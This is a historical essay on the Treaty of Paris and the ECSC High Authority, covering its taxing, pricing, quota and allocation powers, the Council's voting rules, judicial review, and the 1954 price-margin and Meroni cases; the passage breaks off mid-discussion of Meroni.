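### Which fears the treaty bore out

The fear for public ownership proved groundless, since the treaty did not affect ownership. The High Authority received no power to order a pit to close, so Strachey's picture of South Wales was wrong. Churchill had worried that lower continental wages would undercut British exports, but Philip explained in May 1951 that the treaty forbade wage cuts as a means of economic adjustment. The fear about planning had more substance, because the High Authority could limit output in a slump and intervene in exports in a shortage, and a planning government would certainly want to keep both decisions for itself.

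Joining would have hurt Britain's Commonwealth trade somewhat. The common market covered only its members' European territories, but a member that enjoyed tariff preferences in its overseas territories had to extend them to the other members. British steelmakers would therefore have lost their advantage over German and French rivals in the colonies. This rule would presumably not have covered preferences in independent countries such as Canada and Australia.

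Churchill had also insisted that Britain's large output must count in the voting. The treaty partly met this demand. The negotiators had added a Council of Ministers to the original French scheme, and a country with more than a fifth of the Community's coal and steel production by value carried extra weight in some of its votes. But Britain could have had at most two of the nine members of the High Authority itself.

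Edelman's charge that the members would answer "to no-one at all" was too strong, because a two-thirds majority in the Common Assembly could force all nine to resign. But no government could dismiss a member for a decision it disliked, and voters could not dismiss members at all. Attlee's narrower complaint, that the authority would not be responsible to governments, accurately described what France had intended.

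Edelman was partly right, too, about national ties. Seidel shows Monnet defending the High Authority's independence early on: he turned down the German government's plan for its internal organisation and opposed a permanent German mission in Luxembourg. Yet when a group of senior officials proposed an administration of four or five large divisions, the members rejected it, partly because it would not have given every country a division to lead. They created twelve divisions and services instead. Pierre Uri, a close colleague of Monnet's, complained that they had fought over posts for countries and individuals. National loyalty therefore affected who got the jobs, but that is not the same as members taking orders from their governments.

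### A lost opportunity?

In *The Schuman Plan and the British Abdication of Leadership in Europe* (1995), Edmund Dell, a former Labour minister, argued that Britain gave up the leadership of western Europe by staying out. Acheson, in his memoirs, called the refusal Britain's great mistake of the post-war period. Milward, in his official history of Britain's European policy, instead treated the decision as part of a considered national strategy. Britain still traded across the world, and its governments wanted to use that position while it lasted.

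The documents of 1950 support parts of both views. Refusing the principle was reasonable given what the government believed about planning and Parliament, and the treaty did keep the independent, binding authority it objected to. Refusing to attend the talks is harder to defend. By 2 June ministers had a written French statement that only a ratified treaty would commit them, and the Dutch then showed that a government could enter the talks with a reservation and still sign the treaty. Eden told the Commons on 26 June, six days into the talks, that the idea of the High Authority already seemed "considerably modified".

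Macmillan's proposal gives some reason to doubt that the plan would have survived British participation, as the critics tend to assume. Even the party that wanted to attend would have proposed a design in which governments kept the final say, and it would have represented a country that produced half of western Europe's coal. Without Britain in the talks, the Six could agree on an authority that neither British party was prepared to accept.

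## What the High Authority could order firms to do

The treaty the Six signed in April 1951 let the High Authority tax every coal and steel producer in the Community, inspect its books, regulate its prices and, in an emergency, limit its output. The strongest of these powers were a last resort. Article 5 allowed direct action on production only when circumstances made it "absolutely necessary". Article 57 required the High Authority to prefer indirect methods, such as persuading governments to steady their own purchases or intervening in prices and trade.

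The High Authority could issue some orders on its own. Before issuing others, it had to consult the Consultative Committee or the Council, but it did not have to follow their advice. A few orders needed the Council's assent, so the ministers on the Council could block them.

The High Authority's dependence on the Council varied most in a crisis. It could fix maximum or minimum prices after consultation alone, but it needed the Council's assent to limit production. In a shortage, the Council could first decide unanimously how to share out coal and steel. If its ministers could not agree, the High Authority shared out the supplies itself.

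The table follows the 1951 English text published by CVCE.

| Power (article) | What the High Authority could do | Whose advice or approval it needed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (47) | Demand figures and check them | None | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day of the violation |
| Levy (49, 50) | Tax output at up to 1% of its average value | Council's advice on the method; two-thirds of the Council to go above 1% | Surcharge of 5% per quarter of delay |
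| Investment (54) | Bar outside finance for a project that relied on forbidden subsidy or protection | None, after a hearing for the parties | The sum wrongly spent |
| Price lists (60) | Make firms publish their prices and keep to them | Consultative Committee's advice | Twice the value of the irregular sales, or four times for a second offence |
| Price limits (61) | Fix maximum, minimum or export prices | Advice of the Consultative Committee and the Council | As for price lists |
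| Dominant firms (66, paragraph 7) | Fix one firm's prices, or its production or deliveries | Advice of the government concerned | As for prices, quotas or allocation |
| Production quotas (58) | Limit each firm's output in a slump | Consultative Committee's advice and the Council's assent | The value of the excess output |
| Allocation (59) | Share out coal and steel in a shortage | Consultative Committee's advice; the Council decides if unanimous, otherwise the High Authority | Twice the value of goods that a firm failed to make or deliver, or diverted |

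### Information and inspection

Under Article 47 the High Authority could collect whatever information its work required and send officials to verify it. In each country these officials had the same rights as the national tax officials. A firm that evaded its obligations or knowingly supplied false figures risked the fines in the table. These were based only on turnover in coal and steel, so if a steel group also built ships, its shipbuilding revenue did not count.

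In return, the High Authority had to keep firms' secrets, including their customer relations and the breakdown of their costs. A firm harmed by a leak could sue for damages.

The Ruhr Authority had backed down when the German delegation refused to give it detailed production plans. The High Authority, by contrast, could question firms directly and fine those that did not answer. Most of its other powers depended on this one, since it could hardly limit a steelworks' output without knowing what it produced.

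### The levy

Articles 49 and 50 gave the High Authority its own tax. The levy was a percentage of each product's average value, so it worked as a fixed charge per tonne. For coal, the High Authority based this value on producers' average receipts per tonne, according to its *Changes in the markets for coal, iron ore and scrap metal* (1953), part of its first general report. It deducted 12 per cent from each mine's net output to allow for coal that the mine used itself or gave to its miners.

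The High Authority collected its levy from firms without going through national treasuries. By the end of 1952, it had identified 574 mining firms and 434 iron and steel firms as liable and appointed 20 banks to collect from them, according to De Feo's *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU* (2015), a study for the European Parliament. De Feo calls the levy a genuine European tax and notes that the later Community treaties contained nothing like it.

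*High Authority Decision No 3-52 ECSC* (1952) set the first levy rate at 0.3 per cent from January 1953 and provided for it to rise in stages. CVCE's *Changes in the ECSC levy rate* lists the later rates.

| From | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| January 1953 | 0.30% |
| March 1953 | 0.50% |
| May 1953 | 0.70% |
| July 1953 | 0.90% |
| July 1955 | 0.70% |
| January 1956 | 0.45% |
| July 1957 | 0.35% |

The levy stayed just under its legal ceiling for two years and then fell by more than half. The early revenue paid for staff, repaid advances from the governments and built up a guarantee fund to support the High Authority's borrowing. Once that fund existed, the High Authority presumably needed less revenue. Levy money could also pay for retraining and allowances for workers who had lost their jobs, normally provided that the worker's government contributed at least as much. According to CVCE's *The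 economic and social role*, a Community magazine announced in March 1960 that such aid had made it possible to retrain 110,000 workers.

The High Authority acted somewhat less freely than the treaty allowed, even over its own tax. It could legally set any of these rates without anyone's permission, but De Feo finds that it always consulted the Council first. When it decided to cut the levy in 1955, it obtained the ministers' agreement but did not tell the Common Assembly, whose members accused it of giving up its independence.

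German and Dutch mines, whose production costs were clearly below the Community average, also paid a second levy during the first years of the common market. The proceeds helped Belgian and Italian mines, whose costs were above the average. De Feo describes this levy as a rebate for Germany and the Netherlands, at 1.1 and later 0.9 per cent, but the decisions he cites set the rate of an "equalisation levy", and the High Authority's 1953 report shows that German and Dutch mines paid it.

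### Loans and the investment veto

The High Authority could borrow, but Article 51 let it use the money only to make loans. Under Article 54 it could, without a vote in the Council, lend to coal and steel firms for their investments or guarantee what they borrowed elsewhere. It needed the Council's unanimous assent to finance other works that mainly served the two industries, which might include a harbour for shipping coal.

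The High Authority could borrow without a government guarantee because Article 50 allowed it to use the levy for debt payments that its own borrowers failed to cover. In April 1954, within two years of its starting work, the United States government lent it 100 million dollars. De Feo counts five long-term loans in 1954 and 1955, including this one, worth 117.5 million dollars in all.

The High Authority passed the money on without commission, apart from a bank charge of 0.25 per cent, and its borrowers paid much less interest than they would have on similar loans in most countries. Firms therefore had good reason to want its approval, but it would not finance more than 30 per cent of an investment, so they had to find the rest themselves.

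The High Authority had only limited power to stop an investment. It could require firms to submit their plans in advance, and could then send an opinion to the firm and its government. The firm could normally ignore this opinion. But if financing the project or running the finished plant would need subsidies, protection or discrimination that the treaty prohibited, an unfavourable opinion had the force of a decision, and the firm could spend only its own funds on the project. If the firm used other money, the High Authority could fine it up to the amount wrongly spent.

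Even this veto could not stop a profitable steelmaker from building new furnaces with its own reserves. The veto protected competitors from subsidised plants, but it did not replace the Allied ceiling on German steel. In normal times the treaty set no limit on any country's steel capacity or output.

### Published prices

Article 60 specifically prohibited firms from cutting prices temporarily or in one locality to gain a monopoly, and from charging buyers differently for comparable purchases, especially because of their nationality. To expose such practices, the High Authority could require every firm to publish its prices and conditions of sale.

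A firm calculated its prices from a place it chose, called a base point. It could not charge more than its published price for a comparable sale, but it could charge less to match a competitor whose published price plus transport was lower for the buyer. A Belgian mill bidding for an order in Stuttgart could lower its price to match a German mill's delivered price there, but could go no lower unless the High Authority had set a wider limit. Firms could also match offers from outside the Community if they reported the sale.

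The price-list rules for coal and iron ore took effect in the spring of 1953. Each producer had to print its price list, send it to the High Authority at least five days before using it, and give a copy to anyone who asked. The list had to describe the product in enough detail for buyers to compare offers, including the ash content of coal. The ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 31-53* (1953) covered price lists for steel, and another decision of the same day made firms responsible for breaches by their agents and sales agencies.

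Article 63 extended this control to some buyers, including dealers who produced no coal or steel. The High Authority could require firms to write its pricing rules into their contracts. If a customer repeatedly broke those rules, the High Authority could temporarily forbid Community firms to deal with that customer.

Steel firms soon strayed from their published price lists. Carret (2023), in *Distribution of Power and Ordered Competition*, a study of the High Authority's decisions and the lawsuits they provoked, recounts that the High Authority responded in 1954 by giving firms some legal leeway. Several governments sued, and in its first judgment the Court held that firms had to publish prices before charging them. The Court's legal adviser had sided with the High Authority, arguing that publication was supposed to help prices adjust to the market and would fail if it kept them from changing.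 The argument had some merit, because a firm that had to announce every price cut in advance also gave its competitors notice of it.

### Price ceilings and floors

Article 61 let the High Authority fix maximum prices when it judged them necessary for the treaty's aims, which included the lowest possible prices for consumers. It could fix minimum prices if a "manifest crisis" existed or was imminent. The treaty used that term for a collapse in demand serious enough to justify production quotas. The High Authority could also limit export prices where it could supervise them effectively. It had to ask the Consultative Committee and the Council whether to act and at what level, but their answers did not bind it. If it did nothing, the Council could vote unanimously to "invite" it to set a limit.

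The ECSC High Authority used this power on coal almost at once. All six governments controlled coal prices until February 1953. The High Authority feared that mines would raise prices sharply when those controls ended, because customers could not easily use less coal. Competition would not hold prices down at first either, because monopoly sales organisations still handled trade between the member countries and a shortage of dollars limited purchases of American coal.

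In March 1953, after consulting both bodies, the High Authority set price ceilings for the main coalfields. Each category of coal in a coalfield had a maximum average price, and no grade within the category could sell above a second, absolute limit. Scarce grades such as coking fines, the small coal that goes into coke ovens, had their own ceilings. Mines could set their own price lists within these limits. The High Authority set no ceilings for coalfields where it expected competition from the largest producers to restrain prices.

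The High Authority kept the new price ceilings as close as it could to existing prices, so at first they served to prevent increases rather than to make coal cheaper. They were supposed to be temporary, but Carret shows that the High Authority kept them on Ruhr coal until 1956 because a single organisation sold the Ruhr's coal, nearly half of the Community's output, and its members did not compete with one another. When three sales agencies replaced the organisation that year, the High Authority lifted the ceilings. Price controls then remained only in Belgium, until early 1958.

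The High Authority left iron ore prices free, because most French steelmakers owned the mines they bought from, and a higher ore price only moved money between their own accounts. For scrap, it set maximum prices and made firms pay into a fund that lowered the cost of imported scrap to the Community level. Carret notes that the contributions ran to millions of dollars and led to many lawsuits. The High Authority left steel prices mostly free. According to a 1953 report published by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, most governments had done little in the steel market except fix maximum prices, and those controls ended when the common market opened.

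### Orders to a dominant firm

Article 66, paragraph 7, of the treaty let the High Authority intervene when a firm was too strong for effective competition and used its position against the treaty's aims. The treaty did not prohibit market dominance itself. The High Authority first had to send the firm a recommendation and allow a reasonable time to comply. If the firm did not comply, the High Authority could, after consulting the firm's government, fix its prices and conditions of sale or tell it what to make and deliver.

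Of the High Authority's powers, this one came closest to running a company, and the High Authority could use it without a crisis or the Council's assent. It covered both public and private firms, so in principle France's nationalised coal company could have received such an order.

### Quotas in a slump

The treaty banned firms from agreeing among themselves to fix prices, limit output or divide markets, but Carret points out that it gave the High Authority much the same powers. The drafters distrusted private cartels, but after living through the depression of the 1930s, they did not trust free competition to cope with another depression either.

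Before imposing quotas, the High Authority had to conclude that falling demand had produced a manifest crisis and that indirect methods would not be enough. It then consulted the Consultative Committee and asked the Council of Ministers for its assent. If the Council agreed, the High Authority discussed the figures with firms and their associations and gave each firm an equitable quota.

Article 58 also let the High Authority use a milder measure than quotas, a charge on every tonne a firm produced above a chosen reference level. The money would go to firms whose output had fallen below the level the High Authority envisaged, mainly so that they could keep their workers. A firm with low costs might choose to pay the charge and keep producing above the reference level. Under either quotas or charges, foreign suppliers could take the business that Community firms gave up, so the High Authority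 could accompany quotas with recommendations that governments restrict imports.

If the High Authority failed to act, the Council could order it to introduce quotas, but only by a unanimous vote. Quotas were easier to end, because they lapsed when the High Authority or a government proposed ending them, unless the Council voted to keep them. That vote had to be unanimous among the six ministers if the proposal came from the High Authority, but a simple majority was enough if it came from a government.

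The High Authority could set minimum prices without the Council's assent, but these did not increase demand, so unsold coal would pile up at the pithead if mines kept producing as before. Production quotas were a more effective remedy for a slump, but they required the assent of the Council's ministers, who refused when the High Authority asked for quotas in 1959.

### Allocation in a shortage

The procedure was almost the reverse for a serious shortage, the treaty's term for scarcity grave enough to justify sharing out supplies. The High Authority consulted the Consultative Committee, decided whether a shortage existed and, if so, reported it to the Council. The Council could stop the High Authority from proposing measures only by a unanimous vote.

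The Council then had to decide, again unanimously, which uses had priority and how much coal and steel would go to the two industries themselves, to exports and to other consumers. The High Authority used those priorities to draw up production programmes that firms had to carry out.

If the ministers did not agree unanimously, the High Authority divided the supplies among the member states itself. It had to base the shares on each country's consumption and exports, regardless of where the coal or steel was produced, so West Germany could not claim a larger share of coal because it had mined it. The Ruhr Authority had never been able to decide how supplies were divided among countries.

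A minister who disliked the compromise on offer could therefore block it, but the High Authority would then make the division itself. That might even have appealed to a government that expected to do well out of shares based on consumption. France, which depended on German coke, would probably have had less to fear from a deadlock than Germany.

The High Authority divided supplies among countries, but each government distributed its country's share at home. The government had to consult the High Authority about the amounts for export and for its coal and steel industries, and the High Authority then divided the industries' portion among firms. To discourage cheating, Article 59 let the High Authority redistribute any shortfall in a country's planned exports at the next allocation. If a government undersupplied its own mines or steelworks and Community output of a product fell as a result,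 its next share of that product would fall by the same amount.

Coking coal was still scarce in early 1953, and the ECSC High Authority considered imposing compulsory allocation under Article 59. It had kept an existing coal allocation in force for the first weeks of the common market. It then decided not to introduce the full system, provided that producers delivered the minimum tonnages they had said were available and that exports of coking coal and coke outside the Community did not rise. The six governments and the producers had already given undertakings about exports. Supplies were improving anyway, so the threat of compulsory allocation may not have made much difference, but the High Authority could offer not to impose it in exchange for those promises.

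### A worked example

In an invented example, a steelworks has a quota of 800,000 tonnes for the year but makes 850,000. Its steel costs 80 dollars a tonne to make and sells for 100 dollars. The levy is 0.9 per cent of the average value, which is also 100 dollars a tonne.

- **Levy.** The works owes 90 cents a tonne on everything it makes, or 765,000 dollars. If it pays a quarter late, the surcharge can add up to 38,250 dollars.
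- **Gain from the excess.** The extra 50,000 tonnes sell for 5 million dollars and cost 4 million to make, so the works gains 1 million, ignoring the levy on them.
- **Quota fine.** The maximum fine is the full value of the excess, 5 million dollars. After paying it, the works has lost 4 million on the extra steel.
- **Refusing inspection.** The firm's turnover is 85 million dollars. For withholding its records it risks a fine of 850,000 dollars, plus about 11,600 dollars a day. After a full year that comes to 5.1 million dollars.

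With these numbers, overproducing is worthwhile only if the firm thinks its chance of a full fine is below one in five. Hiding the evidence for a year could cost the firm slightly more than the quota fine. If the High Authority instead charged 25 dollars for each tonne above the reference level, the firm would owe 1.25 million dollars on the excess and would do better to stop at 800,000 tonnes.

### Collecting fines

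The High Authority could fine firms but not governments. It had to hear a firm before fining it, and the firm could appeal to the Court. Under Article 92, it relied on national authorities to enforce its fines by the same procedures as domestic debts, and a government's only part in this was to certify that the decision was genuine.

The High Authority does not seem to have relied on heavy fines to deal with firms in the 1950s. Carret's account of its decisions and court cases mentions price ceilings, refusals and lawsuits, but no fine on a firm. There may have been some, but their absence from the account fits the way the High Authority handled price lists. When steel firms broke the price-list rule in 1954, it tried to relax the rule. In December 1957 it sternly reminded the Ruhr sales agencies that they had to submit new prices before charging them. The treaty allowed a fine of twice the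 value of the sales for both breaches. Perhaps the High Authority was being prudent, since it also needed these firms to supply its figures and pay its levy.

### What lay outside its reach

**Ownership.** Article 83 left this alone, though the High Authority could order the break-up of a merger that violated the treaty's competition rules.

**Wages.** Under Article 68, employers, unions and governments went on setting wages as before. The High Authority could not set a general wage level, but it could intervene if a firm used abnormally low wages to undercut its competitors, or cut wages in order to compete. It could issue a recommendation and fine a firm that ignored it up to twice what the firm had saved.

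**Trade with other countries.** Article 71 left most trade policy, including tariffs and licences, to the governments. They had to tell the High Authority about planned trade agreements that involved coal or steel, and it had ten days to object to any clause that interfered with the treaty. In a shortage it could restrict exports to non-members, but only with the Council's assent.

**Transport.** Governments also kept control of rail freight rates, as long as they did not discriminate by a cargo's country of origin or destination.

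**Arms production.** The treaty's production and pricing rules applied to firms that produced coal or steel, not to a factory that bought steel to make guns. The High Authority could demand a steelworks' output figures and examine its sales, which might have revealed an unusual flow of steel to arms makers. But it could not inspect the arms factory under Article 47, limit the factory's production, or order a steelworks to refuse to supply the factory because it made arms.

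This would have changed little in a shortage. The ministers could decide unanimously whether arms came before or after houses and cars. If they did not all agree, each government decided how to use what remained of its national share after exports and the needs of its own mines and steelworks, and could send all of it to arms factories. The High Authority could then influence how much steel a country had, but not what the country made with it.

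## The checks written into the Treaty of Paris

Schuman's declaration of May 1950 named only one institution, the High Authority, and said little about who could overrule it. The treaty signed in April 1951 added a council of ministers, a court and a parliamentary assembly, and set out the High Authority's powers article by article.

### From the June draft to the treaty

Monnet always proposed some checks on the High Authority. Maurice Lagrange, a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, helped draft the treaty and later served at the Community's Court. In *The Court of Justice of the European Communities from the Schuman Plan*, Lagrange (1979) recalls that on 12 June 1950 Monnet's team showed French officials a proposal that already included an arbitration tribunal and a parliamentary body to which the High Authority would answer. France gave the other five delegations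 a similar forty-article working document on 24 June. The idea of a council of ministers came shortly afterwards.

The Dutch delegation, led by Dirk Spierenburg, wanted governments to be able to appeal against the High Authority's decisions to a committee of ministers, which would rule by a qualified majority. Like the plan Macmillan put forward that August, this would have let ministers reopen decisions already taken. Belgium and Luxembourg also wanted ministers to have a role. The conference settled on a Council that would intervene only in cases the treaty defined, mostly by giving or refusing its assent before the High Authority acted.

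Alter and Steinberg (2007) write in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* that the Dutch "foiled" Monnet's plan for a highly independent planning body. The Dutch did win substantial concessions, but the High Authority could still tax, inspect, fine and cap prices without the Council's formal assent. Alter and Steinberg therefore go too far when they add that its policy measures needed that assent.

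The assembly was less disputed, and Lagrange remembers no objection to the principle of having one. The German delegation, led by the law professor Walter Hallstein, took a more federal view than the others and favoured a strong parliament and a court with constitutional powers. The Belgians cared more that the treaty should define the High Authority's powers precisely.

Lagrange joined the French team in early October, when it was redrafting the treaty. Monnet had by then dropped the idea of letting the High Authority write its own rules of procedure. Since the treaty would now state what the High Authority could do and how, judges could compare each decision with the text, as the Conseil d'État did with the acts of French officials. The other delegations had been thinking of arbitration between states and objected at first. Lagrange himself worried that a court might paralyse the High Authority.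 But the conference's legal committee accepted the French idea and drafted the articles on the Court in about twenty days.

The French delegation also had to persuade French steelmakers, who feared that the High Authority would be a dictatorship that answered to nobody. The delegation told them that the Court would protect them against arbitrary decisions better than French law did.

At the last moment the lawyers added two Advocates General to the Court, on the French model. An Advocate General is an independent member who gives a public opinion on each case before the judges decide it. The conference had decided against letting judges publish dissents, partly because these opinions would make the opposing arguments public. The new posts also helped to divide the jobs among the member states. France and Germany took one each, the Netherlands had a second judge to make the number of judges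 odd, and Italy got the presidency of the Court.

### How the Council voted

Where the treaty required the Council's assent, Article 28 offered two ways to obtain it. The first was an absolute majority, four of the six ministers, that included at least one state producing a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. The second was for a tie, when three votes were enough if the High Authority maintained its proposal after a second reading and two of the votes came from states that met the one-fifth threshold.

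Based on output figures from the time, only West Germany and France were above that line. Belgium, the next largest producer, mined about an eighth of the coal and made a slightly larger share of the steel. The votes below are invented.

| For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France, Belgium, Luxembourg, Netherlands | West Germany, Italy | Carried, because the four include France |
| Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg, Netherlands | West Germany, France | Lost, because the four include neither large producer |
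| West Germany, France, Luxembourg | Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | Carried after a second reading |
| France, Italy, Belgium | West Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands | Lost, because only one large producer is in favour |

Together, France and West Germany could block any measure, and they needed only one other vote to pass a measure on which the High Authority insisted. Neither could block a measure alone, and each needed two allies to defeat a proposal that the other supported.

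The six ministers could vote yes or no in 64 combinations, 25 of which gave assent. For any one minister, the other five could vote in 32 ways. The German and French ministers each decided the outcome in 15 of these, and the other four ministers in seven each. Luxembourg therefore had as much voting power as Italy, which had more than a hundred times its population.

This rule applied to ordinary assent, including the assent to production quotas that the High Authority failed to obtain in 1959. Some measures required a two-thirds or unanimous vote of the Council, regardless of how much each country produced.

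### What the Court could annul

A government or the Council could ask the Court to annul a decision or recommendation of the High Authority on any of the four grounds in Article 33:

- The High Authority had no legal power to act.
- It had broken an essential rule of procedure.
- It had violated the treaty or a rule of law relating to it.
- It had misused a power, by exercising it for a purpose other than the one for which the treaty granted it.

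The Court could review the conclusions that the High Authority drew from economic facts only if the applicant alleged a misuse of powers or a clear misreading of the law. For example, if the High Authority declared a shortage of coke and a government disagreed, the Court would not normally make its own estimate of demand. It could still annul the decision if the High Authority had skipped a compulsory consultation.

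Firms had a narrower right to sue. A steelworks could use all four grounds against a decision addressed to it, such as a fine. Against a general decision, which applied to the whole industry, it could allege only a misuse of powers that affected it. Lagrange notes that most member states gave firms broader rights to sue in their own courts.

Challengers had one month to bring a case against a High Authority decision, which stayed in force unless the Court suspended it. The Court could also order compensation for harm caused by the Community's faults. If the High Authority failed to act when the treaty required it to, an affected government or firm could complain to it. If the High Authority did not respond within two months, its silence counted as a refusal, which the complainant could challenge in the Court.

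Under Article 37, the judges came closer to ruling on an economic question. A government could complain that something the High Authority had done, or failed to do, was likely to cause "fundamental and persistent disturbances" in its economy. The High Authority had to consult the Council and then decide whether the danger was real and what to do about it. The Court could review whether that decision had sufficient grounds. Belgium, where coal was expensive to mine, was an obvious candidate to use the article.

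### The Assembly and the choice of members

The Assembly could question the High Authority and had to debate its annual report in public. If a delegate moved to censure the report, the Assembly had to wait at least three days and then vote openly. To pass, the motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all 78 delegates, which meant 52 votes if everyone voted and 40 if 60 or fewer did.

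A successful censure forced all nine members to resign, though they stayed on to handle current business until the governments replaced them. The Assembly could not remove individual members, amend a decision or choose the successors, and the treaty did not stop governments from reappointing the same people. The Assembly never passed a censure. It usually exerted influence by asking questions and complaining in public, as it did when the High Authority cut the levy in 1955 without telling it.

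Governments had more influence through appointments. They chose the first eight members by unanimous agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. After six years, the agreement of five of the six governments was enough, although each had a limited right of veto. At a general renewal, a government could reject four people freely. If it rejected a fifth, another government could ask the Court to set the veto aside as abusive.

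Individual members were hard to remove. Only the Court could dismiss one, at the request of the High Authority or the Council, for gross misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the office. But terms were renewable, so a member who wanted to stay had some reason to keep the governments' goodwill.

Administrative spending had separate controls. The presidents of the four institutions, chaired by the president of the Court, fixed staff numbers and pay scales and approved the Community's administrative budget. The Council appointed an independent auditor.

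### Consultation and reasons

The Consultative Committee had between thirty and fifty-one members, with equal numbers of producers, of workers, and of consumers and dealers. The Council appointed them, choosing the producers and workers from lists on which their organisations had to name two candidates for every seat. Members were not supposed to take instructions from those organisations. The High Authority could set the committee a deadline of at least ten days.

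The committee's opinions did not bind the High Authority, but failing to ask for one could invalidate a decision. Italy used this argument in the price case described below. The High Authority replied that Italy had raised it too late, but the judges said they would have examined the point even if nobody had mentioned it. In the committee's minutes they found a collection of views on the main changes, which they accepted as an opinion. The committee therefore did not have to hold a formal vote or agree on a text.

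The High Authority also had to state its reasons for every decision and mention the opinions it had been required to seek. In 1968 the Court explained in *De Wendel and Cie SA v Commission of the European Communities* that the reasons had to include the facts and considerations on which the decision rested, so that judges could review it, but did not have to answer every objection.

### States that broke the rules

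Against governments, which it could not fine, the High Authority had a slower procedure under Article 88:

1. It heard the government's side, recorded the breach in a reasoned decision and set a deadline for putting things right.
2. The government had two months to appeal to the Court, which could review the whole matter.
3. If the government lost, or simply did nothing, the High Authority could ask the Council for permission to apply sanctions. This required a two-thirds majority, or four votes.
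4. It could then withhold money that it owed the state, or let other members depart from the common market's rules to offset the harm, for example by restricting that state's steel.
5. The government could appeal again. If the sanctions failed, the High Authority had to bring the matter back to the Council, and the article provided nothing further.

An accused government kept its vote in the Council, unlike Germany under the Ruhr agreement, and any of the six states could face the same accusation.

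Firms could sometimes set the procedure in motion by suing the High Authority for being too lenient with a government. In April 1956, the Court let a group of Luxembourg steelmakers challenge the High Authority's silent refusal to find a member state in breach of the treaty over a public body that dealt in coal.

The judges became more cautious in 1960, in disputes over road haulage. They reasoned that Article 88 went far beyond what classical international law allowed against states, so they had to interpret it strictly. Lagrange, who was then still at the Court, thought a strict reading was right for sanctions but questionable for the first step, which only recorded a breach. In the same cases the Court held that the High Authority could make rules only where the treaty expressly allowed it. The High Authority could still send governments recommendations about their obligations, and these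 had legal force.

### Gaps and amendments

The first part of Article 95 allowed the High Authority to take a decision for which the treaty made no provision if this was necessary to achieve one of the Community's stated purposes. The High Authority first had to consult the Consultative Committee and obtain the unanimous assent of the Council, so any one government could block the decision.

The second part allowed the institutions to adjust the High Authority's powers without a new treaty. It applied only after the five-year transition period, and only if experience had revealed unforeseen difficulties or the coal and steel market had changed profoundly. The High Authority and five of the six ministers had to propose the change together. The Court then checked that the change did not alter the Community's aims or the balance between the institutions. The Assembly then had to approve it by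 three-quarters of the votes cast, with at least 52 of its 78 delegates voting in favor.

These thresholds were high, but a single outvoted government could not veto the amendment, and no national parliament had to ratify it. Any larger amendment needed a conference of governments and ratification by all six states. Lagrange records that the Community used both parts of Article 95.

### The price margin of 1954

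The first case to reach the Court concerned steelmakers' price lists. The common market for steel had opened during a mild recession, and firms were soon selling well below their lists without issuing new ones. Advocate General Lagrange (1954), advising the judges in *Opinion of Mr Lagrange*, gave two explanations: producers in each country had clearly agreed on their lists together, and they feared that publishing a cut would make prices fall faster.

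For eight months the High Authority watched and punished nobody. On 7 January 1954 it issued three decisions:

- **Decision 1/54** allowed a firm to depart from its list if it treated all comparable sales alike.
- **Decision 2/54** required a new list only when a firm's actual prices for a category of product differed from its published ones by more than 2.5 per cent on average over the previous 60 days. It also cut the notice for a new list from five days to one.
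- **Decision 3/54** made firms report their average, largest and smallest deviations twice a month.

Suppose a mill listed a steel bar at 100 dollars a tonne, sold half its output at that price and the other half at 95. Its average price was 97.50, just within the margin, so it did not have to publish anything. But it had to show that the purchases made at 100 were not comparable to those made at 95.

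The French and Italian governments sued, as did two associations of Italian steelmakers. France argued that the treaty used published prices to expose discrimination. If a mill's prices could change every day without notice, only sales made at the same moment would be comparable, and the ban on discrimination would be meaningless. Competitors would also find it hard to match a price they could not see. France added that the High Authority had misused its power over price lists, because the treaty had other articles for lowering prices and dealing with suspected cartels.

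Article 60 required publication "to the extent and in the manner" that the High Authority prescribed. The High Authority argued that this power to decide the extent allowed it to exempt small and temporary changes. It also argued that compulsory price lists helped producers act together to keep prices up. One of its members had said that under the old rules it would have become "the cartel police".

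Lagrange found the treaty's wording inconclusive, so he turned to its general aims. These included both published prices and prices that moved freely, and he thought the margin a reasonable compromise between them. He admitted that it had worked imperfectly. For the first months most firms had given the full 2.5 per cent off, which the trade called the "Monnet discount". He also thought many list prices had probably been too high from the day the new rules began. But he told the judges that their task was to rule on the system's legality, whatever they thought of the High Authority's supervision, and he advised them to dismiss the case.

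The judges disagreed with the man who had helped to write the treaty, ruling on 21 December 1954 that the duty to publish price lists allowed no exception and that a list had to be published before any sale made under it, according to the summary in *France v ECSC High Authority*. In Italy's case, decided the same day, the Court of Justice (1954) annulled only the article of Decision 2/54 that contained the margin. It upheld the other two decisions in full and made the High Authority pay its own costs and half of Italy's.

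The two associations had a harder task, because firms could challenge a general decision only for misuse of powers. The headings of the Court of Justice's *Assider v High Authority* (1955) show one association presenting its complaints about discrimination and fines as misuse of powers. By then, the governments had already won the main point. A firm with a good legal argument against a general rule was better off persuading its government to sue.

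The ruling protected buyers' right to know the price in advance, but it did not make steelmakers follow their lists. According to Alter and Steinberg, the High Authority admitted in 1954 that breaking the price rules was more common than keeping them. They find it ironic that the High Authority was "the only actor truly being held to ECSC rules". Of the earlier scholars they cite, William Diebold took the margin as a sign that the High Authority could not enforce its rules, and Ernst Haas took it as a sign of flexibility. The facts set out in Lagrange's opinion seem to fit Diebold's reading better. Before it relaxed the rule, the High Authority had neither fined firms for ignoring their lists nor acted against the price agreements it suspected, though it had the power to do both. Lagrange thought that proceeding against the suspected cartel would have been a declaration of war on nearly every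 steel producer in the Community, just as the market opened.

### Meroni and delegated power

The second test concerned the fund through which steel firms subsidised imported scrap. The High Authority had left two private bodies in Brussels to run the fund and set each firm's contribution. Two medium-sized Italian steel companies, both called Meroni, did not pay. The High Authority then issued two enforceable demands, and the companies asked the Court to annul them.

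*Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021) reconstructs the dispute from the Court's newly opened case files. Meroni complained that nobody had explained how the Brussels bodies had arrived at the sum. It also said that large Italian steel companies dominated those bodies, and that the system would drive small firms to "total economic collapse". A calculation that looked technical could therefore decide which competitors survived. The High Authority first answered that it wasn't responsible for what the Brussels bodies decided. If the Court had accepted this, firms would have had to pay a compulsory charge they could not effectively challenge.

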